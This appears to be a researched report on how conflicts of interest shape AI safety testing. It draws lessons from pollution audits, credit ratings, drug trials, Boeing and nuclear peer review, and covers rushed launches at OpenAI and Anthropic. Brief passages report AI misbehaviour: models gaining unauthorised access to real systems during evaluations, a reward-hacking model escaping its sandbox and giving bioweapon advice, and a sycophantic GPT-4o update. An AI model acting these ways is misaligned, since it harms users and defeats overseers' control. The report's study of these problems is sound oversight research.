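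Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but collecting and analysing the required samples at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the samples. The regulator trusted the audits so little that it mostly reviewed them as a formality.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate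 half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors had also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to put it slightly under the limit, because that keeps the plant out of trouble without looking too good.

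Across all pollutants, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by about 29 percentage points under the old rules and about 5 points under the new ones. Better auditors joining the new scheme cannot explain the result, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant had not hired it.

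Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest reports probably changed behaviour at the dirtiest plants because those plants had more reason to fear the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

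The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped just when the bonuses for accuracy began, which is some weaker evidence that the bonuses mattered. The size of the drop in pollution depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, though a smaller drop remains when the researchers limit the influence of those readings. Two years may be too short to see whether auditors would eventually corrupt the people who check them. Even so, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300.

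### When the client pays for an opinion

A second team can check a reading of a plant's emissions by measuring them again. But an AI developer's judgment that a model is "below the threshold" is more like a credit rating or an accountant's opinion, on which two competent people can honestly disagree.

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's before 1974, but its ratings rose to match Moody's after it started charging issuers.

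The average rise in S&P's ratings was small, about a fifth of a rating category, but it saved an issuer in 1974 around $51,000 a year in interest. The ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, which suggests a conflict of interest.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) supports another reading of the same episode. It found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better, and faster, at predicting defaults. On this reading, S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low, and the new ones contained more information, plausibly because a company tells more to an agency it has hired. The two studies can both be partly right, since a paying client can give an inspector better access and also a motive to be lenient. Access matters for AI because an evaluator may see very little without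 the developer's cooperation.

Later evidence is less favorable to the rating agencies. Research described in the Review of Finance found that rating errors "follow the money", with agencies most generous to whichever class of debt was earning them the most at the time. Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that within a single agency, the team that monitored complex debt products judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. The monitoring team's distance from the sale may be part of the reason.

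Charging investors for ratings instead does not remove the problem, because investors want particular ratings too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that the client's position biased participants' ratings even when investors paid. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a bad rating.

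Inspectors can favor the company that hires them without lying. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm five difficult cases in which the rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. This gap appeared even though the clients were imaginary, no money was at stake, and the consent form's title, "Auditor independence and bias", should have put the auditors on guard. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but that difference was not statistically significant.

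Their next experiment tested whether people believed their own biased judgements. Students and local residents acted as buyers, sellers and advisers in the sale of an invented company that a panel of experts had valued at $14 million. After advising their clients, the advisers gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it was close to the experts' figure. Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Some advisers received a flat fee, so they had nothing to gain from helping their client, but the bias did not differ significantly with the method of payment.

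The advisers knew their role had affected their valuations but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their figures by an average of $130,000, but those figures were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a third experiment, 57% of advisers bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were that close.

Advisers who hoped for future business accepted their client's figure without changes only 17% of the time, compared with about half for the other advisers. Two-thirds of the changes they suggested pushed the price further in the client's favour, so an observer could mistake their frequent changes for independence.

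These results probably differ from those in Gujarat, where a flat fee and pay for accuracy were part of a package that worked, because the tasks were different. Gujarat auditors could report what the instrument showed, and they knew that somebody might repeat the measurement. Advisers valuing a company had to form an opinion after arguing for one side, and paying people to be accurate helps much less when they already think they are.

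### What a check of the method can miss

Drug companies sponsor many of the trials of their own products, and researchers have studied the effect for decades. In its 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that those papers drew on more than 8,000 trials.

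Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked. If half of the independent studies found that it worked, for instance, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Cochrane rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

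On the usual checks of method, the sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients randomly and following them up, and better at blinding, which means keeping people in the trial from knowing who gets which treatment. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, said in a statement from the University of Sydney (2017) that researchers had no validated way to detect such subtle biases.

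These comparisons are observational, and a company might sponsor trials mainly of products it already has good reason to think will work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. That explanation doesn't easily account for the gap between results and conclusions. The pattern has also continued among prominent trials. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding.

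An AI developer's system card can be slanted in the same way, even if every test in it was well run. The US drug regulator can partly correct for this in medicine by demanding a company's underlying trial data and reanalysing it. Companies still run the trials, but the regulator does not have to rely only on their published summaries.

### A code of conduct without penalties

In 1988, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, the US chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members pledged to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with their neighbours, but in its early years the programme had no real sanctions for companies that did not follow them.

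Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government records of toxic emissions to compare members' plants with others, adjusting for size and industry. They found no evidence that members improved faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. Dirtier companies had been more likely to join. The programme may have let them share in a good reputation without doing the work to earn it.

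Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that membership did not reduce pollution, but found fewer accidents at members' plants. This fits the economics of externalities, since an explosion damages the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. It suggests that voluntary codes for AI will do most to prevent the failures that developers already have reason to fear.

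### How Boeing employees certified the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from one sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. Boeing employees acting for the government had done much of the work of certifying the aircraft as safe.

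The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has long relied on manufacturers' staff for this work because it has too few engineers to check everything. An FAA office of a few dozen people supervised about 1,500 Boeing employees in the programme. The FAA used to appoint the engineers, and they reported to it. By the time of the MAX, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers, though they were still supposed to represent the FAA.

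Boeing had added the MCAS software because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

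According to the 2020 final report of the US House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and he considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. The committee found that Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known about the session, but it found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

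Boeing had a commercial reason to treat the software as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. The House report also cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

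The FAA's own staff were not a reliable defence either, even though they worked for the government rather than Boeing. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but left the aircraft flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing.

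A single disaster can't show how often delegated certification fails, and American airliners had become extremely safe under various forms of it. In 2020, an expert committee appointed by the US transportation secretary defended delegation and advised against dismantling it. Congress kept the system later that year, but gave the FAA a say over which individuals may act on its behalf and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them. Those changes affected who picks the inspectors and who can pressure them, two things the researchers also changed in Gujarat.

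### Why nuclear operators listen to their peers

American nuclear power is the usual example of an industry that polices itself well. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran reactors created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other operators, visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and grade the plant. INPO does not publish the grades but shares them among the companies' chief executives, so they know whose plant is rated worst when they meet each year.

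Plants did get better. They had far fewer emergency shutdowns, and their output rose from less than 60% of its potential around 1980 to about 90% in the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but no controlled trial tested its effect. The government regulator also tightened its rules after the same accident, and owners had good financial reasons to keep their reactors running.

INPO's force came only partly from embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's grades into account in its premiums, so a bad grade costs money. INPO also has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down. Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), showed how much the commission's backing mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its managers to fix it. In 1987 the commission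 closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives soon left.

The title of Rees's book refers to the companies' shared fate. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, so each operator had a reason to care how safely the worst one ran its reactors. Most of them were also regional monopolies at the time, so they lost little by showing a visiting engineer from another company how they worked. A presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, but warned that oil companies compete more and guard their technology more closely.

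Even with these advantages, INPO's peer reviewers missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a thin layer of lining. Government inspectors had missed it too.

AI developers also share a fate to some extent, since a disaster at one could bring harsh rules for all. But they are direct competitors with secrets to protect, and if one got a bad grade from its peers, no regulator would have the power to close it.

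### How well the analogy holds

AI evaluation differs most from the Gujarat audits in measurement. The Gujarat regulator had a numerical limit for each pollutant, and the colleges used the same methods as the auditors. AI evaluators often have neither set limits nor shared methods. METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol that defensible scoring rules can give very different results, so disagreement between two evaluators would not prove that either was dishonest. Paying evaluators for accuracy also requires a trusted answer to compare theirs with. Random re-checks could still work for the more mechanical parts of testing, such as confirming that a developer ran the tests it described and got the scores it reported.

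There are also very few developers. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms to share them. An AI evaluator that upsets one leading developer could lose a large part of its possible work. Duflo and colleagues raise the possibility that a small market might help honest inspectors by making reputations easier to track, but they add that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without a regulator. Having so few developers also makes it more practical for a public body to watch all of them closely.

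AI systems change quickly, which makes outside checks harder. An annual audit suits a textile plant that can use the same boiler for years, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. An evaluator who has to learn a new company's systems for each assignment will struggle to keep up, which is an argument for assignments longer than the one-year rotation that might suit a factory. Longer assignments also give an evaluator more time to adopt the company's point of view, although Moore and colleagues found no significant effect when they varied how well advisers knew their clients.

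Finally, other industries eventually learn whether their inspectors were right, because bonds default and aircraft crash. The nuclear industry created INPO in response to an accident. The catastrophes that concern AI developers most have not happened, so an evaluator who wrongly dismissed the risk of one might never find out.

Not all of these differences weaken the case for worrying about self-assessment. Bias can affect judgments most when evidence is ambiguous and mistakes go undiscovered, and both are common in AI testing. Gujarat's remedy would be harder to apply to AI, because much of its success depended on being able to repeat measurements to check them.

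The auditors in Gujarat were outsiders with certificates, limits on how long they could serve one client and a court order behind them, yet they still passed plants that were breaking the law. An outside evaluator whom an AI developer selects, pays and can replace may therefore be little better than the developer's own staff, and could do harm if readers trust its verdict more. This need not happen, because some evaluators care more about their reputation for honesty than about the next contract, and who pays them varies. But people outside the company have good reason to ask who chose the evaluator, whether the developer can drop it after a bad result, and whether anyone else will repeat part of the work. It also matters who will act on the evaluator's findings. In Gujarat, the plants that cleaned up were those with the most to fear from the regulator.

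## What safety testing costs in time, staff and computing power

The developer in the invented example skipped four weeks of testing because each week of delay would have cost it $100 million. Outsiders can't know the exact figure for a real developer, but reported figures from 2026 suggest that $100 million a week is about right and that the tests themselves cost little compared with the delay.

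### What a week of delay costs

Anthropic projected revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a market commentary that cites Wall Street Journal reporting. The projection is unaudited. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $43.6 billion a year, or about $840 million a week. First-quarter revenue was $4.8 billion, about $370 million a week, so these figures date quickly.

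Delaying one model would cost much less than $840 million a week, because customers would keep paying for the older ones and the company would lose only the extra revenue from the new one. When Anthropic postponed the training of its next model in November 2026, its existing models stayed on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

Not all of that extra revenue would have been profit. Anthropic expected to spend 56 cents on computing for every dollar of second-quarter revenue, according to INDmoney, an investment platform that was also relaying the Journal's reporting. The company recovers that money if a delay frees chips it can use for something else, but not if it has already committed to pay for the chips and has no other use for them.

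| Extra revenue the new model would bring | Weekly loss if the company recovers no computing costs | Weekly loss if it recovers all of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $84 million | $37 million |
| 20% | $168 million | $74 million |
| 40% | $336 million | $148 million |

The percentages in the left column are guesses, since outsiders do not know how much revenue any one model adds. The table also leaves out customers who switch to a competitor during the delay and never return, a loss that could be large. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Some customers, however, would wait and place the same orders later.

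### What the tests cost

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody had published, known as zero-days. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, said that building the test responsibly meant buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, and bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

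Twenty zero-days would cost $1 million to $2 million. Anthropic takes in $840 million a week, or that much every 12 to 24 minutes. The estimate covers one ingredient of one kind of test and leaves out staff and computing power, but it suggests that a price too high for a small evaluator would hardly matter to a developer. When Canal raised the problem with one frontier developer, the company told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but it would put other people's systems at risk.

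Safety testing is limited more by time than by money. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach a usage cap. This press report doesn't cover how much time the developers' own teams get. A few extra days can matter, as Anthropic said of its overdue round of tests in 2024.

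Testers' reliance on developers' goodwill may explain the caps better than a shortage of chips does. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". He attributes short testing periods and limited access to this. The prices above fit his explanation, because more computing power would let testers finish sooner, which is probably worth much more to a developer than the computing power would cost.

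Testing earlier would also reduce the conflict with launch dates. Some evaluators want outside testing to happen during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could do harm before its release. Testing during training also has a commercial advantage, because it delays the launch only if the tests find a problem or if the model later changes so much that testers have to repeat them.

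### How many people and chips work on safety

The leading developers do not say how many people they employ on safety. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gives an estimate, requested from the London business-intelligence firm Glass.ai after the developers declined to provide figures. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which is at most 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

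OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but again gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 people materially understated the real number. Glass.ai's method could err in either direction. It counted temporary fellows and people who report bugs for rewards, but would have missed staff whose public profiles don't mention safety. Even if the true number were three times the estimate, it would be only about 10% of employees.

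A few specialists might be enough to run safety tests, so a small share of staff does not prove a shortage. Safety work left undone for lack of people would be stronger evidence, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a case. Developers train models partly in reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward a model for succeeding. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing these tasks faster than it could check them. Staff had to judge every task that the automated checks flagged, and faults accumulated faster than staff could fix them. This admission goes against the company's own interest, so it deserves some weight, though it concerns checks on training rather than tests before release.

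To do thorough audits, outside auditors may have to compete with developers for the same scarce specialists. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, or it cannot check that role's work (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

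There are even fewer figures on computing power. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it devotes between 6% and 12% of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the task, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. Monitoring generally means watching models while they work, so outsiders can infer little from this figure about evaluations before release or safety research. To compare testing with training, they would need to know how many staff hours and how much computing power a developer used on each for a particular model. None of these statements includes that breakdown.

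### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years.

OpenAI had promised a fixed amount of computing power, not a fifth of everything it would later acquire. Suppose the company had 100 units when it made the promise and doubled its supply every year. The promised 20 units, spread evenly over four years, would come to 5 a year. That is 5% of the supply in the first year but only about 0.6% in the fourth, when the company would have 800 units.

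The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) then cited half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it had never received anything close to 20%. They said executives had routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. One said nobody had told the team whether to expect equal amounts each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but the same person said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

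Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about whether the shortage existed from the start or got worse after the board's failed attempt to fire chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Leike said under his own name that his team had been "struggling for compute", as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* also reported.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. In a letter later that summer, it assured US senators that it would keep the promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It added that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. The original announcement partly supports this reading, because OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". But OpenAI also described the new team there as its main bet in basic research, so the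 team had good reason to expect a large part of the 20%.

Both accounts could be true if the team received little computing power and OpenAI counted other safety work towards the total. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the literal promise. Outsiders can't tell whether it is on course without knowing which work it counts and how much computing power that work has used.

The dispute was about long-term research rather than pre-release testing. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike by describing an approach that put much more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical work for future ones. Testing might therefore have benefited from the change that ended the Superalignment team.

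### How Anthropic and OpenAI moved staff in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers from model training to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults.

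These are company statements, but they show a real trade-off, since Anthropic gave up months of work on new features to free engineers for security. Moving many staff to security need not improve testing, however. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked the security of evaluations, especially those run by third parties. In July it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such evaluations.

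According to Mathur, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards when it announced in November that it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It also postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He announced it eleven days after the company's stock market debut, so having new shareholders does not seem to have prevented it.

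A reported reorganisation at OpenAI is harder to interpret. The Financial Times reported that in July the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists, according to an update to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Even if the Financial Times is right, the specialists might spend as many hours on testing as before. But they might find it harder to push for a delay if they report to the people responsible for the launch date.

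### Which safety work pays for itself

Some safety work also makes a product better, so counting only the time, staff and computing power it takes overstates the conflict between safety and commercial goals. For example, Anthropic repaired training environments in which some faulty tasks rewarded cheating. A model that has learned to cheat is a bad programmer as well as a dangerous one. To study the danger, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. None of the public models that Anthropic put through the same cybersecurity simulations behaved as badly.

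Security work can also pay for itself by preventing the theft of a model the developer spent heavily to build. Other failures are expensive too. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warns investors about legal liability, tighter regulation, slower deployments and damage to business customers' trust.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible practices help a company recruit, and that competitors copy those practices when candidates explain why they chose Anthropic. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an obvious interest in saying so. But he also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, which it would not have needed to do if safety were always profitable.

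Even work that is worth the effort in the long run can conflict with a launch. Repairing the training environments probably improved later models, but it required a month-long freeze and took staff time that could have gone into building new tasks. A developer that expects a competitor to release a model next month may put off such repairs even though it knows they are worthwhile.

The conflict is sharper for tests that cannot improve the product, such as a test of whether a finished model could help someone design a pathogen. If the model fails, the company has to add safeguards or delay the release. The company may still want the test, because its safety framework requires a result or because a record of careful testing could help in court. But a framework that requires a result encourages the company to get a pass and may not encourage it to search hard for a failure.

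Tests of safeguards can help a company's business by showing that it is blocking harmless requests and losing customers for no benefit. Companies have the least commercial reason to try harder to draw out a model's abilities after it has passed a test, run a second test to check the first, or search for abilities the model may be hiding. This work takes time, and its most likely effect on the business is to delay the launch.

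## Releases where testing and launch dates conflicted

Most of the known cases in which a safety doubt conflicted with a launch come from OpenAI, but this may only be because its staff talk to reporters more than other companies' staff do. Outsiders hear of such a case when somebody leaks it or the company announces it. If employees leaked one rushed launch in ten, two known cases would mean there were probably about twenty. Companies also have more reason to announce a pause than a hurried test, so nobody can tell from the public cases which is more common. The better-documented cases still show how a developer reached a particular decision.

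### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, in May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, its safety policy for catastrophic risks. According to a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal republished, OpenAI's leaders set the date, and some safety staff felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet it. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and the testers fitted the evaluations into one week. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the newspaper's three sources, who all spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation.

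A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete the tests but admitted the timing was "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team began rehearsing a few weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

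The fallback plan was a good idea. A company with a tested model in reserve can reject the new one and still launch on schedule, so its testers have much less reason to explain away a worrying result. But the plan could not help if the tests missed something, and hurrying made that more likely. The team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time to analyse them.

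OpenAI's safety testing as a whole lasted much longer than a week. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* records that more than 100 outside red teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, tested the model from early March to late June 2024, starting about two months before the launch and continuing for more than a month after it. Some of the later work may have covered multimedia features that OpenAI held back at launch, so the continued testing does not prove that the company released something untested.

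The critics and the company's representative agree that the framework's evaluations took one week, so that fact is fairly secure even though the sources are anonymous. They disagree about whether a week was long enough. Employees had expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new process as an afterthought. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

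### Days where testers once had months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers less time to evaluate its models. The newspaper's eight sources said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days, and that the tests had become less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons. When another reporter asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

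Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the change. A team with ready-made automated tests can do in days what took months when people were still inventing the tests. A company that releases models more often may also be testing a smaller update each time.

Neither explanation is fully reassuring. Automation does less to speed up elicitation, since testers need time with a new model to find out what it can do. Small changes also accumulate. If a company releases five models in a row, each slightly more capable than the last and tested for a few days, the fifth may be very different from the last model that anyone studied for months. Outsiders would need to know which tests OpenAI ran on each model, and which results it carried over from an earlier one, to judge whether that happened there.

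### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its expert testers had doubts. OpenAI explained its decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The release is the best-documented public case of good user ratings outweighing doubts about safety.

The update reached ChatGPT on April 24 and 25 and made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied by celebrating hunger. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the problem.

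OpenAI had meant to make the model better at using feedback, memory and recent information. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to give more answers like those that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

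OpenAI put the update through several kinds of check before launching it.

| Check | What it looked at | Result for this update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | OpenAI reported no failure |
| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Whether people liked the new version | They seemed to like it |
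| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model came across in use | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

The expert testers did not identify sycophancy as a problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its written rules for model behavior explicitly discouraged it, but none of its release tests measured it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, including users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

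OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update that had tested well because a few experienced people had a bad feeling about it. The company says it launched the update because of positive signals from users who had tried the model, and it wrote that this "was the wrong call."

The user trial was a weak check for flattery because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it by asking whether users approved. The better a model has learned to win approval by flattery, the better it should do on such a test. The experts were a more independent check because they compared the model with what OpenAI wanted it to be.

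OpenAI spent the first two days after the launch watching how people used the update. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within days, the public had found a fault that the release process had missed, and OpenAI could undo it almost as quickly. Releasing a model and fixing it later is much more defensible when the fault is like this one than when the model helps someone build a weapon.

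OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and made-up facts, as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good and nobody can measure the problem precisely. It had previously used tests for deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release, and announce even small updates with their known limitations.

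The account is unusually useful because OpenAI admits a bad decision. Willison (2025), who had criticised the company's first explanation as "relatively thin", compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure. OpenAI still doesn't say how many testers had doubts, how strongly they expressed them or who made the decision. It also mentions no deadline, so the case shows how the company weighed its evidence but not what happens when testers run out of time.

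This could have happened even if everyone acted in good faith. The people deciding had to weigh favourable numbers against a vague worry, and many careful managers would have trusted the numbers. But those numbers measured whether customers liked the product, and a company will nearly always have more data on that than on rare harms. OpenAI also had no test for the suspected problem, so waiting for a measured result would have meant building one first.

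### Launches under a disputed rule

Several later disputes concern whether a safety rule applied to a launch at all. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the fullest account of them and includes the companies' answers. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and campaigns for stricter rules. These disputes are the group's strongest examples, so they are not a fair sample of launches.

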